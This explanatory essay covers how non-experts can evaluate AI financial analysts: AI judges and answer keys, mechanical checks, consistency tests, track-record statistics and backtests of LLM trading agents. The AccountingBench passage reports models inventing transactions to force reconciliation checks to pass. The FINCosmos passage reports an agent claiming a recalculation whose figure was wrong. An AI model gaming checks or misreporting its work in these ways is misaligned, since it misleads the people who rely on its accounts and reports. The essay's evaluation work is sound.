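*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead researcher, examined more closely what an AI judge lacks. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with full answers. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write and check. One question asks what a company should show in its 2023 accounts if it leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each of the two years. The answer spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the lease, so the cost for the nine months of 2023 is $7,875, even though the company has paid only $3,000 by then.

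Six AI models answered these questions and 40 others on mathematics and reasoning. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, and any error made the whole answer wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one version of the experiment, a judge saw a right answer and a wrong one and had to pick the right one. It had either no answer key, its own answer as the key, or an answer written by a person. For GPT-4o, agreement with the human graders (Cohen's kappa) was as follows:

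| Key given to the judge | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without an answer key, GPT-4o was a good judge of questions it could answer and a poor judge of those it couldn't. Using its own answer as the key widened the gap, to 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. If the judge's own answer is that the lease costs $3,000, it will pass an answer that makes the same mistake and may reject the correct $7,875. A human-written key fixed most of this problem. The other four judges showed the same general pattern.

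This is a serious problem for anyone who uses an AI judge because they can't assess an answer themselves. They usually don't know whether the judge could have answered the question, so they can't tell which column of the table applies to them.

GPT-4o is an old model, and as a candidate it got only 68.1% of the finance questions right. A current model would get more of them right, but the experiment can't show whether it would judge as badly as GPT-4o did on the questions it still got wrong.

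### Supplying the expertise once

A judge with a human-written key doesn't need to be very capable. When judges marked one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 when given the key, while GPT-4o reached only 0.47 without it. An expert can therefore supply the knowledge once, in the key, and a cheap model can use it to grade any number of answers. In *GDPval*, by contrast, every new comparison takes more than an hour of a professional's time.

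The expert may not even have to write the key. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of key, averaging over the five judges:

| Key | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

Judges did nearly as well with an answer key that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as with a human-written one, and the difference could be chance. But people need to check such keys. GPT-4 wrote the keys for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, which came from a widely used benchmark, and 15 of those keys were wrong or badly reasoned. A wrong key was worse than none because judges mostly followed it, though they occasionally detected the error and overrode the key.

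The experiment makes keys look somewhat better than they would be in practice. The human graders saw the same key and were told to treat it as correct, so a judge that followed the key was bound to agree with them more often. The researchers also wrote questions with one clear answer and dropped the 14% of cases on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Much of a valuation is like the questions they left out. Competent analysts choose different costs of capital, so if the answer key gives only one analyst's figure, the judge could mark other defensible answers wrong, as happens when the key is mistaken.

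Keys also have a more practical limit. They work for testing AI systems on questions that someone has already answered, but an investor with a new note on Calder has no key and would have to do the valuation to write one.

A specialist's rubric can be used for more companies than an answer key can, because the same criterion applies to many of them. For example, a specialist could write that a note on an industrial supplier should list its largest customers and the dates their contracts end. A layperson or an AI judge could then check any such note, and would find that the one on Calder doesn't mention the water utility. Professionals and AI judges can agree fairly well on such criteria, as they did in Lu and colleagues' GAUGE benchmark. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of. One written for pump makers won't help much with drug royalties, and an unusual problem at a single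 company may not be in any rubric.

### High agreement from small panels

Papers on two other finance benchmarks report that AI judges agree closely with experts. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents CNFinBench, a set of Chinese financial tasks that range from summarising company reports to planning a series of steps for an agent. Three AI judges score each open-ended answer against a rubric for that task, and no judge grades its own answers. Three finance experts independently graded a tenth of the samples, and the average kappa between experts and judges was 0.74.

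That is far above the 0.16 that GPT-4o reached in *No Free Labels* when it marked single answers without a key on questions it had got wrong. The rubrics are probably one reason, and the choice of questions may be another. Ding and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the judges, attempt each candidate question up to eight times, and they discarded those on which the attempts didn't reach a consensus. This was meant to remove vague questions, but it may also have removed clear ones that this judge couldn't answer consistently. They also discarded questions that were easy for the models, so the overall effect on agreement is uncertain. An average over so many kinds of task can also hide some on which the judges did badly.

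Agreement is higher still in *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026). A language model plays an investor who has a trading strategy in mind but explains it only when asked. The AI agent must find out what the investor wants, collect market data from the web, test the strategy on past prices and deliver a report. Two financial experts who hadn't helped to build the test graded 30 of these sessions on the four pass-or-fail criteria that an AI judge decides alone. These include whether the strategy is clearly defined and whether the conclusions are supported. Kappa was 0.87 between the judge and the experts, and 0.93 between the two experts.

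The experts in *GDPval* agreed much less, but they had a harder question. They had to decide which of two long pieces of work was better, which meant weighing accuracy against clarity, layout and other qualities. It is easier to agree on whether a report defines its trading rules.

Panels this small can show that the criteria are clear enough for a few people to apply consistently, and that the judge applies them similarly. They are much weaker evidence that other experts would agree, especially experts who trained elsewhere or hadn't read the same guidelines. They are also likely to miss rare failures. If the judge overlooked a disastrous error in one session out of 50, a random sample of 30 sessions would have a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of including none of those failures.

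Agreement also doesn't show that the criteria cover the errors that matter. Cao and colleagues ran 150 sessions, 120 with four AI agents and 30 with a model that had no tools. The simulated investor was satisfied at the end of 35. The AI judge's criteria would have accepted 17 of those 35, but programs that checked the delivered data, trades and results found a disqualifying fault in all 17.

Some of those checks were very strict. Two failed almost every agent session, and without them, two of the 150 sessions would have passed all the remaining checks. Agents also had only five minutes for each reply and often ran out of time. But most of the faults in the satisfied sessions were substantial. In 29 of the 35, the agent left out the record of its trades or the prices, so nobody could reproduce the returns it claimed. In 15, the strategy was not the one the investor had asked for.

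One agent, Kimi Code, reported that the strategy's largest fall in value was 18.96%, within the investor's limit of 20%. The report stated that the agent had recalculated the figures from the record of the portfolio's value, but a program using the same record got 21.91%.

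## Checks that need neither a specialist nor an answer key

The program that caught Kimi Code's mistake repeated a calculation from the agent's own records. This required no opinion about the trading strategy and no expert's answer for comparison. Programs, and people who know no finance, can test many other parts of an analysis in a similar way, by tracing figures to filings, redoing sums, checking that accounts balance, running the task again, or looking for contradictory forecasts.

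### Tracing figures to filings

AI agents now nearly always pass the simplest check, whether a figure appears in the filing they cite. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 540 questions about US filings. Of the figures that a scoring program could check, 95% to 99% matched the cited source.

The more common mistake was to copy a real number that was the answer to a different question. One question was how many Take-Two Interactive shares the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is in the filings but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 reported $542 as "$0.54 million" because it read a column of dollars as thousands.

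Errors like these affected 5% to 15% of each agent's figures and accounted for 68% to 82% of the figures that failed any check. They include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, but even without most of those cases they account for more than half of the failures. Agents did worst on questions about groups of firms, where they attached the number to the right group and item less than half the time. They could retrieve only a limited amount of text for each question, so an agent that can browse freely might do better.

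A lay reader who followed the link to the 256 shares would probably accept them. The scoring program rejected them because Zhu and colleagues had written 216 rules that affect the correct answers, such as which affiliated firms count towards a group's total. Only 22 of them follow an outside authority such as the SEC's instructions, and the rest are the researchers' own choices. Writing these rules took domain expertise, even though running the check doesn't.

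### Redoing the sums

Other checkers work out the answer themselves. The one that Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) present in *VeriFin* has three steps:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures and which formula it needs.
2. A program looks up the figures in the machine-readable tags that companies attach to their US filings. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a fixed list.
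3. The program does the calculation and compares the result with the AI system's answer. It accepts the answer, rejects it, or abstains if it can't establish a figure or the formula.

A check on Apple's operating expenses for the 2025 financial year, for example, adds $34,550 million of research costs to $27,601 million of selling and administrative costs and fails any answer other than $62,151 million.

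In tests on six models' answers to three sets of questions, the checker never accepted an answer known to be wrong. On the largest set, an AI judge accepted 87 wrong answers from one model. That set suits the checker, though, because the researchers built its 600 questions from the same tagged relationships the checker uses.

A rejection was much weaker evidence than an acceptance. GPT-5.5 got only three of those 600 questions wrong, but the checker rejected 40 of its answers, so an evaluator who treated every rejection as an error would have discarded 37 correct answers. Some of these false rejections came from misreading the question, as when the checker compared a correct figure for 2025 with the accounts for 2026.

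### Accounts that balance

A company's accounts contain an error if assets don't equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, or if cash at the end of the year doesn't equal cash at the start plus what came in minus what went out. The GAUGE benchmark automates checks of this kind.

But many errors leave the accounts in balance. Suppose Calder spends $10 million on repairs and records the money as new equipment. Cash falls by $10 million and equipment rises by $10 million, so total assets stay the same. If Calder had correctly recorded the repairs as an expense, assets and equity would both be $10 million lower before tax. The accounts balance either way, but the error overstates pre-tax profit by $10 million.

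A model can also force the accounts to agree. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, which the company Penrose built in 2025 to measure whether popular models could close the books of a real business. Closing the books means recording a period's transactions and confirming that the totals match outside evidence such as bank statements. Penrose reported that the best models did well in the early months, but their errors accumulated. When the totals stopped matching, some models invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones until the check passed, so passing was no longer evidence that the books were right.

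Those models are now old. In APEX-Accounting, a benchmark from July 2026, each task is set at a fictional company at month-end. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that faulty reasoning was the main cause of 59% to 79% of the failures of three top models. A model might identify a discrepancy early on, then omit it from its final entry or contradict it. A reader could notice this by comparing the model's notes with the entry, without knowing which was right.

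A program can make a similar comparison by rebuilding the balance sheet from the model's own entries and checking it against the one the model presents. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports that leading models often fail this test.

### Running the task again

An evaluator can also give a model the same task twice. If the conclusion changes, a reader shouldn't rely on either version without finding out why. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used reruns in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* to test a common shortcut in automated investment research, in which one model summarises a document and another reads only the summary.

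The researchers took 300 management commentaries from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls from large US companies in 2025. A model condensed each text into 20 bullet points. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read either the full text or the summary and estimated the chances that it pointed to a loss of more than 5% on the shares over the next quarter (bearish), a gain of more than 5% (bullish), or something in between (neutral). They averaged the estimates from three readings of each text and used the most likely outcome as the model's classification.

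These views are narrower than buy, hold and sell recommendations, although Klement (2026) calls them that in *Flippin' heck*, because the model was instructed to ignore the share price and not to make a full recommendation.

The model's view didn't always survive a second reading of the full text, so the researchers used that as the baseline. The table shows how often the view changed:

| What the model read the second time | Filings | Earnings calls |
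|---|---|---|
| The same full text | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| An ordinary summary by GPT-5.4 mini | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary written to preserve context | 21.3% | 22.2% |

Without the baseline, the summaries would seem to cause every change. For filings, rereading alone would produce about a third as many changes, leaving roughly 22 percentage points attributable to the summaries. Ordinary summaries by three other models also changed the reader's view more than twice as often as rereading did. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the reader, GPT-5.4 mini's summaries changed Haiku's view on 29.9% of filings and 25.9% of calls. These figures count any change in view, including a move from neutral to bullish, and not only reversals from buy to sell.

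The summaries could do this without containing a false statement. On a call by the defence company Lockheed Martin, managers said they couldn't yet put a figure on the opportunity from the Golden Dome programme and warned of possible further problems on older programmes. One summary presented Golden Dome as a main source of new growth and left out the warning, and Gemini's view went from neutral to bullish. Across the filings, facts that help a reader interpret the main results made up 25% of the source but 9% of the summary. Adding the missing ones back restored the original view in 37% of the cases where it had changed, while adding other facts from the same filing did so in 16% to 19%.

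A lay evaluator could run this test on any AI system that works from summaries, using the full text for comparison. But the test can't show which view is right, and the one based on the summary may be better. Lee and colleagues also tried a more careful way of summarising in a commercial forecasting product. Forecasts from those summaries had an 8.3% higher correlation with later returns than forecasts from the full documents, although the underlying figures are confidential.

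### Forecasts that contradict each other

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes asking a model different questions whose answers have to fit together, rather than rerunning the same question. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. A reader can see this before the tournament, but can't tell from the contradiction alone which forecast is wrong.

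Suppose an AI system says there is a 60% chance that Calder's free cash flow in 2026 will exceed $60 million and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. These probabilities add up to 115%. Someone who treated them as fair prices would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if cash flow exceeds $60 million, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they would lose 15 cents whatever the cash flow turns out to be. Whatever the right probability is, the two forecasts' errors add up to at least 15 points, so at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more.

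Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed loss into a score. They imagine a bettor trading against the forecaster in a market whose prices move with each bet, and calculate the profit that the bettor can be sure of. If p is the probability of an event and q the probability given to its opposite,

score = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

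The score is zero when p and q add up to 1. The Calder forecasts score 0.023, and the researchers count any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check on more than half of the pairs.

An evaluator can find errors in a system that is far better at the task than they are. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns doesn't change who should win, as long as castling isn't possible. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 positions, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An amateur could tell that at least one of the two evaluations was wrong without knowing the correct one.

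It is less clear whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared models' consistency with their later accuracy, and found that the most informative check was on conditional probabilities. If a model gives a 50% chance that the water utility will extend its programme, and an 80% chance that Calder will meet a cash target if the programme is extended, it must give a 40% chance that both will happen. Models that broke this rule more badly also forecast worse, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles.

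For the simpler check in the 60% and 55% example, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, models that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. The study covered only a few models, and stronger ones may be both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass the simpler check every time. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy didn't reliably improve.

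Newer models contradict themselves less on easy checks. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple measures of consistency. Harder tests still reveal contradictions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models and found that two were consistent to within about two percentage points on average, while three persistently contradicted themselves. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasting agents still commonly break basic rules of probability when they answer related questions separately. Consistency and accuracy both improved when a model was shown the reasoning behind each forecast and asked to reconcile them. That seems more promising than adjusting the numbers alone, because a contradiction can lead the model to a mistake in its reasoning.

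### What a clean result leaves open

The Calder note could pass all these checks and still leave out the end of the utility's programme. Five reruns might all produce a value of $20 a share, and the note could add forecasts whose probabilities are consistent with each other.

A rerun would expose the omission only if the model sometimes accounted for the end date. For instance, if the first run relied on a summary that left out the date, a second run from the full filing could give a different value. But if the model fails to account for the date every time, its answers will agree, as the agents in Huang, Menkveld and Yu's study did because they kept making the same choices.

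These checks can rule out an invented figure, a wrong sum or two forecasts that can't both be true, but they can't show that a figure was the right one to use, that a discount rate is sensible or that nothing important is missing.

Passing mechanical checks should reassure a reader less when fewer of the AI system's mistakes come from bad construction. Suppose that 20 of every 100 notes are flawed, and that the checks catch every badly built note without rejecting any sound ones. If bad construction accounts for the same share of flaws as in *MBABench-2.0* (47% for weaker agents, 13% for the strongest), a note from a weaker agent that passes is about 88% likely to be sound, up from 80%. For the strongest agents, the figure rises only to 82%.

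## How long a record must be to separate skill from luck

Tracking outcomes can test judgements that mechanical checks don't settle. An evaluator can see whether buy-rated shares beat the market without having an opinion on Calder's discount rate. But good results can also come from luck, and ruling luck out usually takes far more of them than people expect.

### Returns over time

Suppose a fund buys whatever an AI analyst recommends and beats its benchmark by 3 percentage points a year on average. The volatility (standard deviation) of this yearly lead is 6 points. Dividing the average by the volatility gives a ratio, R, of 0.5. When the benchmark is the risk-free rate, R is the Sharpe ratio.

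Good and bad luck partly cancel out over time. If each year's luck is independent, its effect on the average after T years is typically the yearly volatility divided by √T. The finance economist Cochrane uses this to work out how far luck alone would spread the average returns of different funds. For the AI analyst's fund, it comes to 3 points after four years and 1.5 points after 16. The t-statistic compares the average with this figure:

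t = 3 / (6 / √T) = R × √T

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as evidence of skill, because a fund with no advantage would have one above 2 or below -2 only about 5% of the time. If R is 0.5, reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes 16 years.

Even then, a fund with real skill has only an even chance of reaching 2, because its luck may be bad. An 80% chance takes about twice as long:

| R | Years for t to average 2 | Years for an 80% chance of detection |
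|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

If a developer replaces an AI model after two years, the model would need an R of about 1.4 for its record to have an even chance of separating skill from luck. After one year, the 95% range around a measured Sharpe ratio is nearly 4 units wide. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found a median width of 3.9 for AI trading agents.

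*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five common mistakes in using these ratios, including ignoring the chance of missing real skill and treating the 5% as the probability that a successful fund was merely lucky. Suppose 5 of every 100 AI analysts have an R of 0.5 and the others have no skill. After 16 years, two or three of the skilled analysts and about two of the other 95 will have a t-statistic above 2, so nearly half of those that pass will just be lucky.

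### Counting right and wrong calls

A simpler method is to count how often an analyst's buy and sell calls beat the benchmark in the right direction. If guessing would be right half the time, the number of independent calls needed to detect a true hit rate of p is about

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting real skill.

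| True hit rate | Calls needed | Chance of detection with 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6% |
| 55% | 780 | 17% |
| 60% | 190 | 52% |
| 70% | 47 | 99% |

With 100 calls, an analyst needs about 60 right to pass a test for skill, and someone whose true hit rate is 55% will usually fall short. An evaluator who fails to find skill after 100 calls has therefore learned very little about whether the analyst has any.

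An AI system could produce 780 calls in an afternoon, but they wouldn't be independent. If it rates Calder, a valve maker and a pipe maker as buys, and water utilities then cut their spending, all three calls will probably fail together. When every pair of calls has the same correlation, c, between their results, n calls are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 calls are worth about 17, and no number of calls made at the same time is worth more than 20. An analyst who made 100 such calls each year would need about 46 years to accumulate the equivalent of 780. Measuring each share against its own industry can reduce the correlation, because events that move the whole industry then affect both sides of the comparison.

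Repeating a call does little to separate skill from luck, because weekly buy ratings on one company, each judged over the following year, cover mostly the same days. Wang treats decisions made on the same day as one cluster and adjusts for overlapping periods.

### Steady gains before a crash

A hit rate doesn't measure how much each call made or lost. Someone who gains 2% on nine calls and loses 30% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses money overall. The Sharpe ratio accounts for the size of gains and losses, but it can still make a strategy with small, regular gains and occasional large losses look better than it is.

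Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out how much longer a record has to be when returns have this pattern. Their minimum track record length is the number of periods needed to be 95% confident that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero. If S is the measured ratio per period,

minimum length = 1 + (1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × S²) × (1.645 / S)²

Skewness is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses. Kurtosis is higher when extreme results are more common, and is 3 for an ordinary bell curve. For daily returns that follow a bell curve, a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs a 10.8-year record. That is less than 16 years because the test is only for good performance, which lowers the threshold from about 2 to 1.645.

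*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59 after 24 months. If its monthly returns had followed a bell curve, 15 months would have been enough to separate skill from luck. But its returns had a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2, so the formula requires 35 months, which is longer than the fund's record.

This correction relies on losses that have already happened. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 98% of months and loses 49% in the other 2%, so that it earns nothing on average (0.98 × 1 = 0.02 × 49). It has a 48% chance of going three years without a loss, during which it would gain almost 13% a year with no volatility. The formula would then require hardly any track record, because there are no bad months from which to calculate negative skewness.

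Selling insurance against a market crash or lending to weak companies in good times can produce returns like these. An evaluator who knows finance might recognize the danger from the strategy's holdings years before it appears in the returns.

### Choosing the best of many

A record can also look good because someone picked it from a large number. If 20 people each toss a coin ten times, the one with the most heads will probably have seven or eight, and this isn't a sign of skill at tossing coins. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate the same effect for investment strategies. If N independent strategies have no skill, the best one-year Sharpe ratio among them is expected to be about

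0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the results below it. This comes to 1.57 for ten strategies, 1.90 for 20 and 2.53 for 100.

A developer who tries 20 prompts on last year's share prices can therefore expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio near 1.9 even if none of them has any skill. A buyer who hires the best of 20 AI analysts based on their one-year records has the same problem, even if every developer reported its results honestly.

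A longer record helps because the expected Sharpe ratio of the best skill-less strategy falls with the square root of the number of years. Over five years, the best of 20 such strategies would have an expected ratio of about 0.85. Bailey and colleagues use this relationship to calculate a minimum backtest length, where a backtest is a trial of a strategy on past data. After 45 independent attempts on five years of data, the best skill-less strategy has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) warns against confusing the minimum backtest length with the minimum track record length, which doesn't account for how many strategies someone tried.

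Bailey and López de Prado's *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014) corrects for both the number of trials and returns that don't follow a bell curve. It tests whether the winner's ratio is convincingly above what the best of N skill-less strategies would show, rather than above zero. Suppose the best of 20 prompts has a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 after a year of daily returns that follow a bell curve. Tested against zero, it would pass with 99% confidence. But it is only 0.6 above the 1.9 expected from the best of 20 skill-less strategies, so the confidence falls to about 72%. It would need a ratio of nearly 3.6 to reach 95%.

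The number of trials should include only independent ones. Twenty prompts that differ by a few words may lead to almost the same trades, so they might count as only two or three trials. Someone who knows how the prompts behave can estimate the number of independent trials, but an outside evaluator often doesn't know how many prompts the developer tried. Bailey and colleagues say analysts rarely report that number.

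Testing the winner on new data avoids the problem if the developer looks at that data only once. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, logged every variant they tried and kept the results for their test period locked until they had finalized their methods. Trading rules with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the earlier data failed in the test period.

### What counts as a normal return

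An analyst's lead over the benchmark depends on which benchmark the evaluator chooses. Suppose an AI analyst's picks return 14% in a year when the risk-free rate is 4% and the market returns 12%. The picks are riskier than average, with a beta of 1.25, and about half of their behaviour resembles that of small companies, which beat large ones by 4 percentage points that year.

| What the normal return allows for | Normal return | Left over |
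|---|---|---|
| The market's return | 12% | 2% |
| The market and the picks' beta | 14% | 0% |
| The market, beta and company size | 16% | −2% |

The second row uses the capital asset pricing model, the usual formula for shareholders' required return, which gives 4% + 1.25 × 8% = 14%. The third adds half of the small companies' lead. The same picks look skilful, ordinary or poor depending on the row, even though the prices are undisputed.

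The economist Eugene Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test of whether the market misprices shares also tests the model that defines a normal return. As Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* explains, when the evidence contradicts the combined assumption that the market is efficient and the model is right, it can't show which part is wrong. If an AI analyst's picks keep earning 2 points more than the model predicts, the analyst may be finding underpriced shares, or the model may be missing a risk that the analyst keeps taking.

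A longer record doesn't solve this problem. After 50 years, an evaluator would know the average leftover return very precisely but might still be using the wrong model.

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) compares each fund with a mix of passive portfolios that rises and falls in a similar way, without deciding why those portfolios earned what they did. The return left over is the fund's alpha. An evaluator can then ask whether an investor could have got the same result by holding the passive mix. Calculating alpha takes no domain expertise, but if an AI analyst favours small companies, someone has to realize this before including them in the benchmark. It is also best to choose the benchmark before seeing the results.

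### Luck among fund managers

Fama and French used alpha to study how much skill professional investors have. They start from the fact that investors as a group own the whole market. If passive investors earn the market return, active investors must also earn it on average before costs, so one active investor can beat the market only if another trails it. After costs, active investors as a group must earn less than the market.

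Their data covered actively managed US share funds from 1984 to 2006. Weighted by size, the funds had an alpha close to zero before expenses and about −1% a year after them. That average could still conceal some very good managers, so Fama and French simulated what luck alone would produce for 3,156 funds:

1. They estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's monthly returns, which left a history with the same ups and downs but no skill.
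2. They drew 273 months at random from the period, allowing repeats, and used the same months for every fund. A good month for technology shares therefore lifted many funds together, as it would in reality.
3. They calculated every fund's t-statistic from these months.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the results with the funds' actual t-statistics.

The simulations of returns after expenses assumed that every manager had just enough skill to cover the fund's costs. The t-statistic needed to reach the top 5% averaged 1.68 in the simulations but was 1.54 among real funds, so the best real records were no better than luck would have produced. The worst 10% of real funds had t-statistics below −2.34, compared with −1.32 in the simulations, which is too low for bad luck to explain easily.

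Returns before expenses showed some evidence of skill. The cut-off for the top 5% of t-statistics was 2.04, compared with 1.68 from luck, and the lowest t-statistics were also lower than luck would explain. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before expenses had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, which would put about one fund in six above 1.25%. If a fund with a true alpha of 1.25% has returns that vary around its benchmark by 5 points a year, its R is 0.25, and its t-statistic would take 64 years to average 2.

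Picking funds with good records therefore means picking many lucky ones. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, Fama and French expect low-cost index funds to do about as well as a portfolio of the top 3% of active funds.

However, the simulations may understate skill. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) shows that Fama and French's method can fail to detect skill even when some funds earn large returns for their risk. It also shows that an earlier method by Kosowski and colleagues often finds skill where there is none. This criticism affects the search for exceptional managers but not the poor average performance after expenses, which Fama and French calculated without simulations.

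### Outcomes with less noise

An evaluator can learn faster from outcomes that depend less on what other investors think, such as reported earnings. An analyst can beat a simple earnings forecast without knowing more than the market, and measuring the error doesn't require a model of normal returns.

Suppose an AI system's earnings forecasts miss by 8% on average, while a simple forecast that repeats last year's figure misses by 10%. The gap between the two errors varies from company to company, with a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, we would need about (2.8 × 10 / 2)², or 196, company results. One reporting season could provide that many if the gaps were independent. A recession would throw off many of the AI system's forecasts at once, but it would affect the simple forecasts too, so part of the shared error would cancel out.

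Loan defaults can be even more informative. Suppose 20 of 1,000 borrowers default in a year, and an AI system had ranked ten of them among the 100 riskiest. A random ranking would put about two there on average, and if defaults were independent, it would put ten or more there less than once in 100,000 tries. One year might be enough to show that the system can rank borrowers by risk. It wouldn't show how they would fare in a recession, when many default together, so lending records from good years can have the same weakness as the strategy that gains 1% a month.

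Simple accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. Someone who predicted that none of the 1,000 borrowers would default would be right 98% of the time. Asking for probabilities and scoring those is more useful. The Brier score averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An AI system that gives a 60% chance that Calder's cash flow will exceed $60 million scores 0.16 if it does and 0.36 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25.

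Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If an event has a true probability of q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is luck that no forecaster can avoid. The second is a penalty for giving the wrong probability, and it is zero when p equals q. Without the squaring, a forecaster who believed an event had a 70% chance would do better by saying 100%, with an expected penalty of 0.30 instead of 0.42. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The score would therefore penalise the commercial AI models that Dehkordi and colleagues tested, whose stated probabilities overstated their accuracy.

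A Brier score needs a comparison, because some sets of questions are easier than others. The fairest comparison is usually between forecasters who answered the same questions. In the loan example, a forecaster who gives every borrower a 2% chance of default scores 0.0196. A second forecaster who gives 10% to the riskiest 100 and 1.1% to the rest scores 0.0189, which looks almost the same even though the second forecaster has found half the defaults in a tenth of the loans.

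An evaluator can also divide an analysis into many small questions that will soon have answers. For Calder, these might include whether revenue will grow next quarter, whether a new plant will open on time and whether the water utility will extend its programme by a certain date. Suppose a forecaster can identify events that have an 80% chance of happening, where an uninformed person could only say 50%. The evaluator would need about 56 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Brier scores, compared with 780 calls on shares to detect a 55% hit rate.

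Someone with no knowledge of finance can score the answers, but whoever chooses the questions has to know enough about Calder to include the one about the utility.

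## Backtests and live contests of AI systems

A backtest can simulate a year of an AI system's trading in an afternoon, which seems to avoid the long wait for a track record. It also produces a return that people can read without knowing finance. Researchers have therefore run many backtests of AI trading agents, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model to decide what to buy and sell. These agents place orders instead of writing research notes, but each order rests on a view of a company that later prices can support or contradict.

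### Ninety-one runs without a significant alpha

Wang tested six models on three periods of the US stock market: the rising market of most of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-sized commercial ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies and could change its portfolio of up to ten of them. Each model started with $100,000, couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices, and paid trading costs.

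The table shows total returns. The models' figures come from "blind" runs, in which code names replaced company names and day numbers replaced dates.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Best model's average | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
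| Worst model's average | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |

In 2022 every model lost less than the market on average, but this is little evidence of skill at picking shares. The agents kept more than half of their money in cash that year, so they would probably have lost less whichever shares they picked. Their timing in 2020 was poor. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

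To separate stock-picking from this kind of exposure, Wang compared each run's daily returns with those of the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79.

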